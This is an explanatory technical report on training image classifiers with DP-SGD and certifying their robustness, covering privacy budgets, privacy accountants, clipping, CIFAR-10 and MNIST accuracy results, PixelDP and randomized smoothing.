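# Privacy budget and certified robustness in neural networks trained with DP-SGD

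## The two guarantees: private training data and certified predictions

Differential privacy and certified robustness are mathematical guarantees for machine-learning models. Differential privacy limits how much anyone who inspects a trained model can learn about any one training example. A robustness certificate is a proof that a given prediction will stay the same under every alteration to the input up to a stated size. A hospital that trains an image classifier on its patients' scans might want both, since it owes the patients confidentiality and its doctors will act on the predictions.

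A neural network's privacy guarantee usually comes from its training procedure. The standard one is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which limits each example's influence on every training step and adds random noise. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the companies that have adopted it, and mentions VaultGemma, a large language model that Google trained with differential privacy. The noise tends to reduce accuracy, but its effect on certificates is less obvious.

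### What the privacy budget bounds

Training involves chance. DP-SGD draws random batches of examples and adds random noise, so two runs on the same data end in different models, and one can ask how probable it is that training yields a model of a certain kind. Differential privacy compares that probability across two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that are neighbours, meaning that one is a copy of the other with a single record (normally one training example) added or removed. Take any set $S$ of possible outcomes, and let $p$ be the probability that training on $D$ ends in one of them and $p'$ the probability that training on $D'$ does. The training procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D$ and $D'$ and every choice of $S$,

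$$p \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon} p'.$$

$\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. Because the inequality also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, it limits how far a probability can fall as well as rise.

When $\delta = 0$, adding one patient's scan to the training set can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An outcome with a 1% chance without the scan therefore has at most an $e^{\varepsilon}$% chance with it. By Bayes' rule, the same factor limits how confident an observer who starts at even odds can become, after studying the model, about whether the scan was in the training set.

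| Privacy budget | Factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ | A 1% outcome can rise to | Even odds can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.22% | 55% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 22,026 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

At a budget of 10, the formal guarantee hardly constrains an outcome with a 1% probability. It still constrains much rarer outcomes, since a one-in-a-million probability can rise only to about 2.2%. These limits cover all possible datasets and outcomes, and a particular model may leak far less. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023), a guide for practitioners, puts the typical budget below 1 for simple statistics such as the mean of a column and at up to 10 for deep learning. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, large budgets are popular because the privacy analysis covers the worst case and is often loose, so a developer who relies on theory alone gives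 up accuracy. The 2020 US census release had a budget of 19.61.

The term $\delta$ is a small probability mass by which the bound may fail. Ponomareva and colleagues explain its size with a worst case, a procedure that, for each record present, emits with probability $\delta$ an output that could not occur without that record. Anyone who sees the output knows that the record was there. With $n$ records, the expected number of such exposures is $\delta n$, so the usual advice is to keep $\delta$ well below $1/n$. A common choice is 0.00001, which leaves little margin with 50,000 training examples because the expected number of exposures is 0.5. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD fails less abruptly, since a somewhat looser bound still holds when the original one fails.

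Budgets from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition of neighbours. Some papers define neighbours as datasets that differ by the replacement of one record, rather than by its addition or removal. A replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so a budget of 3 under that definition is roughly twice as strong a guarantee as a budget of 3 under the add-or-remove definition above.

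Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so no computation on the output of a private procedure can weaken the guarantee as long as the computation does not use the training data again. A network built from noisy gradients therefore has the same privacy guarantee as those gradients, and so do its predictions. A developer can also compute robustness certificates for new test images after training without spending any more of the privacy budget.

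The other property is group privacy. A procedure that is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for one training example is $(k\varepsilon,\, k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta)$-private for any group of up to $k$ examples. This guarantee weakens quickly as $k$ grows. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a user who contributes 20 examples to a model trained with a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 10^{-24}$. For that user's examples as a group, $\varepsilon$ is 40 and $\delta$ is $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$.

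### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it. NIST calls the use of such inputs an evasion attack. In one case it describes, researchers made a classifier mislabel road signs by putting black and white stickers on them.

To say "slightly" precisely, write the change as a list of numbers $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$, one per pixel value, on a scale where 0 is the darkest value and 1 the brightest. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

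$$\|a\|_2 = \sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_d^2}, \qquad \|a\|_\infty = \max_i |a_i|.$$

The L2 size of a change to an image combines the changes to all its pixel values, while the L-infinity size is the largest change to any one value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, on the usual 0 to 255 range of pixel values, an L2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, ten by 80, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8. The L-infinity sizes of these four changes are 1.0, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.03. A robustness figure in one measure therefore has no direct equivalent in the other, which makes it harder to compare papers that use different measures.

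One way to measure a classifier's robustness is to run a particular attack on every test image and count how many the model still classifies correctly. This accuracy under attack depends on the attack chosen. As Cohen and colleagues point out, surviving an attack shows only that this attack found no adversarial example. Defences have a poor record. NIST reports that one group of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another bypassed 13 published defences.

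The alternative is to compute a certified radius for each prediction, a distance within which no adversarial example exists. The radius is a lower bound, so the nearest adversarial example may be much further away, and a method may fail to certify an image that has no adversarial example nearby. Randomized smoothing, the most common method, classifies many noisy copies of the image, takes the majority class and derives a radius from the vote. Its certificates hold with a high, chosen probability rather than with certainty, because it uses a finite sample of copies.

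Certified accuracy at a given size is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that size. Clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when nobody has altered anything. Suppose a test set has ten images, with sizes measured in L2:

| Image | Correct when unaltered | Certified radius | Correct after an attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
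| 1 | yes | 1.10 | yes |
| 2 | yes | 0.80 | yes |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | yes |
| 4 | yes | 0.55 | yes |
| 5 | yes | 0.30 | yes |
| 6 | yes | 0.28 | no |
| 7 | yes | 0.10 | no |
| 8 | yes | 0 | no |
| 9 | no | 0.70 | no |
| 10 | no | 0.05 | no |

Clean accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy is 60% at size 0.25 (images 1 to 6), 40% at 0.5 and 10% at 1.0. Image 9 never counts, despite its large radius, because the certificate only guarantees that the model's wrong answer won't change. Accuracy under attack at size 0.5 is 50%, ten points above the certified figure, because the attack failed on image 5, though a better attack might succeed. The share of images that would survive every attack of size 0.5 is therefore between 40% and 50%.

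Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. A classifier that predicts "cat" for every image has an infinite certified radius, because no change to an image can alter its prediction. It also satisfies differential privacy with a budget of zero, because it ignores its training data. Yet its accuracy is only 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Neither guarantee means much without the model's accuracy, since a model that has learned nothing can easily satisfy both.

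Most of the experiments use two standard image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, and is much harder to classify.

### A changed image or a changed training set

The radius in the table covers changes to the test image after training. An attacker may instead insert or modify training examples, which NIST calls data poisoning. A poisoning certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same if up to $R$ training examples differ.

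Differential privacy leads almost directly to poisoning certificates because its inequality already limits how much one training example can affect the trained model, and group privacy extends this limit to several examples. A smaller privacy budget makes the limit tighter. The inequality doesn't cover changes to the test image, so a model with a privacy budget of 0.2 could still change its answer when someone alters a few pixels. Whether private training makes that more or less likely depends on how clipping and noise affect the particular network, which can't be determined from the definition of differential privacy alone.

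Some attacks change both the training data and the test input. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some of the training images and later shows the model a test image with the same patch. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) computes certified accuracies against such attacks for models trained with DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

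### One letter, several meanings

Much of the literature uses the letter epsilon for more than one of these quantities. The confusion arises because PixelDP, an early certification method, borrows the inequality of differential privacy but treats the image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. The inequality then limits how far a prediction can move when pixels change, and it has its own budget. *Heterogeneous Gaussian Mechanism* (Phan, Vu and colleagues, 2019) writes $\varepsilon$ for the budget that protects the training data and $\varepsilon_r$ for this robustness budget, which does not measure privacy. The subscript is easy to miss, and the values overlap. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, $\varepsilon$ runs from 2 to 10 while $\varepsilon_r$ is 8.

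Notation also varies in other papers. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) uses epsilon for both the privacy budget and the distance that an attack may move an image. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) does much the same, but with two typographic forms of the letter. Cohen and colleagues use epsilon for the random noise itself and $\delta$ for the attacker's change to the image. Sigma often stands for the noise that DP-SGD adds to gradients, and just as often for the noise that randomized smoothing adds to images. From here on, this report follows Wu and colleagues in using $\rho$ for the gradient noise and $\sigma$ for the smoothing noise. Epsilon without a subscript is always the privacy budget of the training data.

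### The question as it stood in 2019

According to Phan and colleagues, earlier work had either preserved privacy or derived provable robustness, but not both. They trained networks with DP-SGD and added noise inside them to obtain robustness certificates. Every model they tested still had modest accuracy at small privacy budgets, and they left "better provable robustness under strong privacy guarantees" to long-term research.

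A small privacy budget requires more noise in training, which lowers clean accuracy and therefore the highest certified accuracy a model could reach. Private training may also make the model more sensitive to small changes in its input, so that even the images it classifies correctly have short certified radii. These are separate problems, and better training could fix one without fixing the other. Theorists are still studying the sensitivity. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives a bound on the loss under attack for small networks trained with DP-SGD, and the bound suggests that the noise can make them easier to attack.

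## From the privacy budget to gradient noise and accuracy

In DP-SGD, the developer chooses the noise level, batch size and number of training steps. A separate calculation turns these choices into a privacy budget, epsilon, which does not appear in the update rule. Most developers work in reverse, setting a budget first and then looking for the combination of noise, batch size and number of steps that gives the most accurate model within it.

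### One training step

A network's answers depend on its parameters, a list of numbers that can be millions long. The loss on a training example measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of a batch of examples, moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times.

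Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the private version the form that most later work uses. One step goes as follows:

1. Sample a batch. Each of the $N$ training examples enters it with probability $q = B/N$, independently of the others, so $B$ is the expected batch size.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of every example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If its L2 length exceeds the clipping norm $C$, scale it down to length $C$. Otherwise leave it alone.
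4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\rho C$ to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by $B$, multiply by the learning rate $\eta$, and subtract the result from the parameters $w$.

In one line, with $\xi$ standing for a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} g_i \cdot \min\left\{1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right\} + \rho C\, \xi\right).$$

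After clipping, adding or removing one patient's scan can shift the sum of gradients by at most $C$, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\rho C$ in every direction. With a noise multiplier $\rho$ of 2, the scan can shift the sum by at most half a standard deviation of the noise.

### What fixes epsilon

Four numbers determine the privacy budget of a run: $\rho$, the sampling rate $q$, the number of steps $T$, and $\delta$. The clipping norm doesn't affect the budget because the noise scales with the norm. The size and design of the network don't affect it either. A developer can compute epsilon without training anything, as Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe point out in *R+R*, a replication study of DP-SGD's settings.

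Random sampling greatly reduces epsilon. An example that enters each batch with a probability of 1% plays no part in about 99% of the steps, and an observer doesn't know which steps those are. For 2,000 steps with $\rho = 1.1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, epsilon is a little over 2 with a sampling rate of 1%, but would be about 1,000 if every example took part in every step.

Abadi and colleagues proved that, for budgets that are not too large, DP-SGD is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private if

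$$\rho \ge c\, \frac{q\sqrt{T \ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Under this rule, halving epsilon takes either twice the noise for the same number of steps or a quarter of the steps at the same noise. More noise blurs every step, and a network that stops after a quarter of its training may not have learned much. Nor can clever settings remove the noise altogether, since *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) derives a floor for it.

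Batch size affects the noise in the averaged gradient in two ways. Doubling $B$ doubles $q$, which requires more noise, but step 5 divides that noise by a larger number. If the number of steps stays the same, the two effects cancel and the noise in the averaged gradient doesn't change. If the number of epochs (passes through the training data) stays the same, the run has half as many steps, so $\rho$ needs to grow only by a factor of about 1.4, and the averaged gradient has about 30% less noise.

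### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 60,000 training images, as in MNIST, and runs 2,000 steps with batches of 600. The sampling rate is 0.01, the run makes 20 passes through the data, and $\delta$ is 0.00001.

A quick estimate treats the whole run as a single noisy measurement in which one training example shifts a bell curve by $\mu$ standard deviations:

$$\mu \approx q\sqrt{T\,(e^{1/\rho^2} - 1)}.$$

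This gives $\mu = 0.51$ for $\rho = 1.1$ and $\mu = 0.24$ for $\rho = 2$. To turn $\mu$ into epsilon, one solves a formula by Balle and Wang, which Zaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Differential Privacy Optimizers*, sets out for Gaussian noise in general:

$$\delta = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\, \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right),$$

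where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $x$. The solutions are an epsilon of about 2.0 for $\rho = 1.1$ and about 0.9 for $\rho = 2$. The developer could also reach 0.9 with the smaller noise multiplier by stopping after about 440 steps, or fewer than five passes through the data.

These are estimates. The formula for $\mu$ comes from a limit theorem, which becomes exact only as the number of steps grows and the sampling rate shrinks, and it can understate epsilon. A guarantee needs a privacy accountant, a program that computes a proven upper bound. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which works in three stages:

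- The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with a given example in the training set and its probability without it. For each whole number $\lambda$, the accountant computes $\alpha(\lambda)$, the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda \times \text{loss}}$ in one step, for the worst possible pair of neighbouring datasets.
- These quantities add up over the steps, so a run of $T$ steps has a total of at most $T\alpha(\lambda)$.
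- Every $\lambda$ yields a valid budget, $\varepsilon = (T\alpha(\lambda) + \ln(1/\delta))/\lambda$, and the accountant reports the smallest.

For $\rho = 2$ the best choice is $\lambda = 20$ or close to it. The total over 2,000 steps is then about 12.7, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 11.5, and epsilon is $(12.7 + 11.5)/20 \approx 1.2$. Later work found a tighter way to convert the same totals into epsilon, which lowers the bound again:

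| Noise multiplier $\rho$ | Gaussian approximation | Moments accountant (2016) | Same totals, later conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A hospital that relied on the approximation to promise its patients an epsilon of 2 would have proof only for an epsilon of 2.4. Microsoft's *DP-SGD Calculator* uses a different closed-form approximation and likewise refers users who need more accuracy to a privacy accountant.

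The drop in epsilon from 2.8 to 2.4 doesn't change the trained model, and tighter accounting has produced larger drops. For $\rho = 4$, $q = 0.01$ and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues obtained an epsilon of 1.26, where the best earlier composition method gave 9.34. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that gains from a tighter accountant can be mistaken for gains from a better training method, and they ask researchers to state which accountant they used.

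The proof also assumes the independent sampling of step 1. Many implementations instead split the data at random into batches of equal size, but still quote the epsilon for independent sampling. Tramèr and Boneh (2020) did this in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* and found that correct sampling left their accuracy unchanged. Even so, the quoted epsilon is a bound for a slightly different procedure.

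### Clipping bias and noise

Clipping damages training differently from noise, because it distorts the average gradient and larger batches don't shrink the distortion. Suppose a network has one parameter and a batch has four examples, whose gradients are 10, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 1.75. With $C = 1$, the clipped gradients are 1, −1, −1 and −1, which average −0.5, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. The example with the large gradient, perhaps an unusual image that the network badly misjudges, has lost most of its influence on the update.

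The noise, by contrast, has an average of zero, but its size grows with the network. Its typical L2 length in step 4 is $\rho C\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the number of parameters. For a million parameters and $\rho = 1.1$, this length is $1{,}100\,C$. The clipped gradients of 600 examples can add up to at most $600\,C$, and only if they all point the same way.

For years, many researchers concluded that large networks were unsuited to private training, so they used small ones or updated only part of a network. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) continues this work. On CIFAR-10, it lists accuracies of 64.4%, 71.1% and 72.8% at three privacy budgets, against 55.2%, 60.8% and 68.5% for an earlier DP-SGD baseline. The gap is larger at the two smaller budgets, as expected if noise limits accuracy, but the figures come from papers that used different networks and privacy accountants.

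The length of the noise vector overstates the harm to accuracy, though. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all directions, and along any single direction, including that of the true gradient, its standard deviation is $\rho C$ however large the network is. Noise perpendicular to the gradient reduces accuracy only to the extent that the loss is sensitive to those directions. Consistent with this, Abadi and colleagues found that widening their MNIST network did not reduce its accuracy, and Tramèr and Boneh's most accurate models had more trainable parameters than the networks they outperformed.

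A large clipping norm $C$ leaves the gradients undistorted but small relative to the noise, while a small $C$ distorts them but keeps them larger relative to the noise. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) explains this by dividing the update by $C$, which the learning rate can absorb, so that the noise no longer depends on $C$. Once $C$ is below the length of the shortest gradient, lowering it further changes nothing, because every example's gradient already has length 1 after the division. Earlier studies had found that a wide range of small clipping norms works about equally well if the learning rate is adjusted to match. De and colleagues take this to suggest that reducing the effect of noise may matter more than avoiding the bias from clipping, and they fixed $C$ at 1 throughout.

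### Clean accuracy on MNIST

On MNIST, DP-SGD lowers accuracy only slightly. Abadi and colleagues compressed the images with a private version of principal component analysis, then trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units in batches of 600, using noise multipliers of 8, 4 and 2 for privacy budgets of 0.5, 2 and 8. Tramèr and Boneh replaced the learned early layers of a network with ScatterNet, a fixed set of wavelet filters that respond to edges and textures. These filters aren't trained, so they use no privacy budget, and DP-SGD has to fit only a linear classifier on top.

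| MNIST model | Year | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | about 1 | 2 | about 3 | 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer (Abadi and colleagues) | 2016 | 90% | | 95% | | 97% | 98.3% |
| Linear on ScatterNet (Tramèr and Boneh) | 2020 | | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.7% | | 99.3% |

The ScatterNet budgets in the "about" columns are 1.2 and 2.93. At a budget of 2, the linear model's accuracy is within one percentage point of its accuracy without privacy, so MNIST leaves little room for improvement. MNIST accuracy is also a poor predictor of accuracy on harder tasks.

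More recent papers don't always report higher accuracy. *Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering* (2025), whose method smooths the gradients over successive steps, reports about 92% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 1, about three points above plain DP-SGD in the same experiments. The 2020 linear model is six points more accurate at nearly the same budget.

### Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10

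Private training lowers accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. Abadi and colleagues reached 67%, 70% and 73% at budgets of 2, 4 and 8, but they had learned the early layers from CIFAR-100, a related dataset that they treated as public. Their figures therefore aren't directly comparable with those in the table below, which lists networks trained from scratch, meaning without any public images, all with a $\delta$ of 0.00001 or close to it.

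| CIFAR-10 model | Year | $\varepsilon = 1$ | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterNet features (Tramèr and Boneh) | 2020 | 60.3% | 67.2% | 69.3% | | |
| Wide-ResNet, 16 layers (De and colleagues) | 2022 | 56.8% | 64.9% | 69.2% | 71.9% | 79.5% |
| Wide-ResNet, 40 layers (De and colleagues) | 2022 | 56.4% | 65.9% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Small convolutional network with smoothed gradients (*Enhancing DPSGD via Per-Sample Momentum and Low-Pass Filtering*) | 2025 | 54% | | | | 65% |

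Without privacy, a 40-layer Wide-ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, exceeds 95% accuracy. The private version loses about 14 points at a privacy budget of 8 and nearly 40 at a budget of 1, where its accuracy is 56%. Its certified accuracy at a budget of 1 therefore cannot exceed 56%.

Tramèr and Boneh's result was surprising because learned features had long outperformed handcrafted ones in ordinary image recognition. On CIFAR-10, their models matched the best earlier accuracy for a network privately trained from raw pixels, 66.2%, with a budget of 2.6 instead of 7.53. Their explanation is that private training works with small learning rates and a limited number of steps, and a classifier on handcrafted features learns quickly under those conditions, even without privacy. They estimated that a network trained from raw pixels would need about ten times as much private data to catch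 up.

De and colleagues closed the gap without extra data by adapting a standard architecture. They started from a 40-layer Wide-ResNet without batch normalization, a common component that DP-SGD rules out because it mixes information from different examples in a batch, so that clipping no longer limits what one example can do. At a budget of 8, this stripped-down network reached 50.8% on a validation set. The following changes, applied one after the other, raised it to 79.7%:

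- Group normalization, which rescales activations within a single image, brought accuracy to 66.3%.
- Raising the batch size from 256 to 4,096 brought it to 70.0%.
- Standardizing the weights of the convolutional layers brought it to 71.2%.
- Averaging the gradients of 16 altered copies of each image before clipping (augmentation multiplicity) brought it to 78.4%.
- Using a running average of the parameters brought it to 79.7%. This costs no privacy, because the guarantee already covers every intermediate model.

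ScatterNet beats the Wide-ResNets at budgets of 1 and 2, and the shallower Wide-ResNet slightly beats the deeper one at 1. De and colleagues found that the best depth increases with epsilon, which fits the arithmetic above. A small budget allows only a short or a very noisy run, and a model that learns quickly makes better use of that budget. ScatterNet's weakness is its low maximum accuracy, since the linear version reaches only about 71% even without privacy.

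### Results since 2022

The next large gain at small budgets came from better initial weights. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained a Wide-ResNet first on synthetic images generated by random processes, then on the private data. They reached 72.3% accuracy at a budget of 1, twelve points more than ScatterNet. Mokhtari and colleagues still describe this as the best approach on CIFAR-10 without public pretraining.

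*FIBER* (Dm, Do and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% accuracy for a small convolutional network at a privacy budget of 1. Its optimizer smooths the noisy gradients over time and then corrects the step sizes for the remaining noise. Both steps happen after the noise is added, so they use no privacy budget. By the paper's formula, the filter at its default setting removes only about 15% of the noise variance in a steady state, and no setting could remove more than half. Much of the improvement therefore presumably comes from other parts of the method, such as the corrected step sizes.

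With a budget of 1 and a small convolutional network, one recent paper thus reports 54% accuracy and another reports 70.7%. Differences this large make it hard to credit an improvement to any single technique. Zaki compared several private optimizers in 2,476 runs under matched conditions and found that plain DP-SGD performed best among those that add fresh, independent noise at each step. DP-SGD beat DiSK, the filtering method on which FIBER builds. Methods that correlate the noise between steps did better than DP-SGD, at least at larger budgets, and one variant also beat it at strict budgets. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) replicated 11 leading techniques and found that some remained effective outside their original experimental conditions, while others were less effective.

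*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports the highest accuracy at a budget of 1, 82.96%, against 56.4% for De and colleagues' 40-layer network. Its guarantee is weaker, however, because the method protects the training images but not their labels, which in a hospital may be the diagnoses. The paper also lists a 2024 result by Monir and Ghinita of 78.4% at a budget of 4, about five points above De and colleagues.

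Results on CIFAR-10 may also overstate how much these techniques help. Mokhtari and colleagues applied De and colleagues' sequence of changes to a convolutional network on ScatterNet features, at a privacy budget of 3. The right normalization raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 55.2% to 68.3%, and all the later changes added less than a point. On EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs, the later changes had almost no effect, and augmentation multiplicity generally made results slightly worse. The sequence seems to suit large networks trained from scratch on small photographs, so a hospital would have to test it on its own scans.

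### Tuning, and the privacy it costs

A developer has to choose the learning rate, clipping norm, batch size and number of epochs, and published advice on these settings conflicts. Abadi and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST was sensitive to batch size and put the best value at roughly $\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training images, or about 245 for MNIST's 60,000. De and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with batch size, and their best CIFAR-10 model used batches of 16,384.

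Morsbach and colleagues tested such claims by drawing 3,822 random combinations of settings across six datasets, six architectures and budgets between 3 and 7.5. The learning rate and clipping norm together accounted for about 60% of the variation in accuracy, and the batch size for less than 2%. Batch size had no consistent effect, and smaller batches sometimes did better. The learning rate and clipping norm compensate for each other, so a large value of one goes with a small value of the other, as one would expect if their product sets the size of the update.

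This is compatible with the results of De and colleagues. Morsbach and colleagues let the learning rate and the clipping norm vary from 0.00001 to 10, and most of the variation in accuracy comes from the many combinations in that range that hardly train at all. Batch size can explain very little of that variation and still add several points of accuracy once the other two are well tuned. The practical order for a developer is to tune the learning rate and clipping norm together, then use large batches if enough computing power is available.

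Tuning also reveals information about the training set, because the choice of the best run depends on every trial. Tramèr and Boneh state that their budgets leave out this privacy loss, as do De and colleagues. Tramèr and Boneh add that it would be hard to account for fully, because even the choice of architecture draws on earlier experiments with the same data. Dm and colleagues ran 100 trials for each optimizer at each task and budget. If a developer repeated such a search on patients' scans and published the best model, the total privacy loss would exceed the epsilon in the tables. The loss is smaller for models that are easy to tune. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, even with its worst settings, Tramèr and Boneh's linear ScatterNet classifier beat the best network trained from raw pixels in the same comparison.

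## How a certificate is computed and where the privacy budget enters it

After training with DP-SGD, a developer has a fixed network and wants to know how far someone could alter each new image before the predicted class changes. Nobody can check every possible alteration. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) introduced PixelDP, which gives a bound without checking them all. Cohen and colleagues later replaced this bound with a tight one, which is now the standard formula for randomized smoothing.

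### PixelDP: the image as a database

PixelDP applies the differential privacy inequality to a single image, treating the pixels as records. The random procedure is the classification, in which the network adds Gaussian noise to the image or to the output of an early layer, then gives each class a score between 0 and 1. Two images are neighbours if they differ by a change $a$ whose L2 norm is at most $L$.

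With enough noise, this scoring procedure is $(\varepsilon_r, \delta_r)$-differentially private for such neighbours. Let $s_k(x)$ be the average score of class $k$ over the noise. Then, for every change $a$ of size up to $L$,

$$s_k(x) \le e^{\varepsilon_r} s_k(x + a) + \delta_r.$$

The average of a score between 0 and 1 is the integral, over $t$ from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds $t$. Differential privacy limits how much each probability can change, so it limits how much the average can change too.

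The certificate follows from applying the inequality twice, once to find the lowest score that the top class could have after the change and once to find the highest score that any other class could have. If the lowest is still above the highest, no change of size $L$ can alter the prediction. In terms of the unaltered image, the condition is

$$s_{\text{top}}(x) > e^{2\varepsilon_r} s_{\text{next}}(x) + (1 + e^{\varepsilon_r})\,\delta_r.$$

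Lecuyer and colleagues used $\varepsilon_r = 1$ and $\delta_r = 0.05$ in their main experiments. If the top class has an average score of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05, a change to the input can at worst lower the top score to 0.31 and raise the runner-up's to 0.19, so the prediction passes the test. If the runner-up has 0.1, the limits are 0.31 and 0.32, and the prediction fails even though the top class's average score is nine times the runner-up's.

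The condition in this test already allows for $\delta_r$, so $\delta_r$ is not a chance that the certificate is wrong. Because no score exceeds 1, an event with probability $\delta_r$ can change an average score by at most $\delta_r$. The certificate is uncertain only because the network estimates its average scores from a limited number of noisy runs. About 300 runs were typically enough, which took 0.42 seconds per image, about 42 times as long as an ordinary prediction.

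For noise on the image itself, the required standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{L\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta_r)}}{\varepsilon_r},$$

which is about $2.5L$ at the settings above. To cover changes of size 0.1, the noise must therefore have a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The developer can also keep $\sigma$ fixed and look for the largest $L$ at which a particular image still passes, which gives each image its own certified radius.

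If the noise is added after the first layer, the developer must also limit how much that layer can amplify a change to the image. Otherwise, training would scale up the layer's output until the noise no longer mattered. This limit serves the same purpose as clipping in DP-SGD. Everything after the noise is post-processing and needs no restriction, so Lecuyer and colleagues could put a small noisy network in front of a large pretrained classifier and certify the combination. This produced the first certificates for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, a network built for changes of size 0.1 had a certified accuracy of about 60% at that size. Its clean accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 95.5% without the noise.

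The noise used to certify robustness does not protect the training data. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their training procedure isn't differentially private, and that private training does not necessarily produce a model with PixelDP's guarantee. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019), which combines the two guarantees, repeats the warning. To get both, a developer needs to add noise to the gradients as well as the image, with a separate budget for each. The heterogeneous Gaussian mechanism of Phan and colleagues, which spreads noise unevenly across a network's features, is used for robustness.

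### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues dropped the privacy inequality and started from the noise itself. Their method needs a classifier that returns one class for each image, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns whichever class the base classifier is most likely to choose when every pixel value of the image receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction then stays the same under every change with an L2 size below

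$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard Gaussian number falls with probability $p$.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that could have produced these probabilities. Noisy copies of the original image form a cloud around it, and noisy copies of the altered image form an identical cloud whose centre is a distance $r$ away. All that the proof assumes about the base classifier is that it assigns a share $p_A$ of the first cloud to the top class. The worst case is the one that gives the top class as little of the second cloud as possible. By an argument that statisticians know as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this worst case divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the change, and the top class occupies the side away from the altered image. Its share of the second cloud is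 then

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same argument, the runner-up's probability can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + r/\sigma)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, a change of size 0.5 can lower the top class's probability to 0.61 and raise the runner-up's to 0.39. Both can reach 0.5 when the change has size 0.64, which is the certified radius. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the radius is 0.26. With 0.5 and 0.5, it is zero, because even the smallest change could alter the prediction.

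The formula is tight because, for every larger change, some base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ has a smoothed prediction that would flip. Improving on it therefore requires further facts about the network. Cohen and colleagues also construct a classifier whose prediction never changes even though its certified radius is close to zero.

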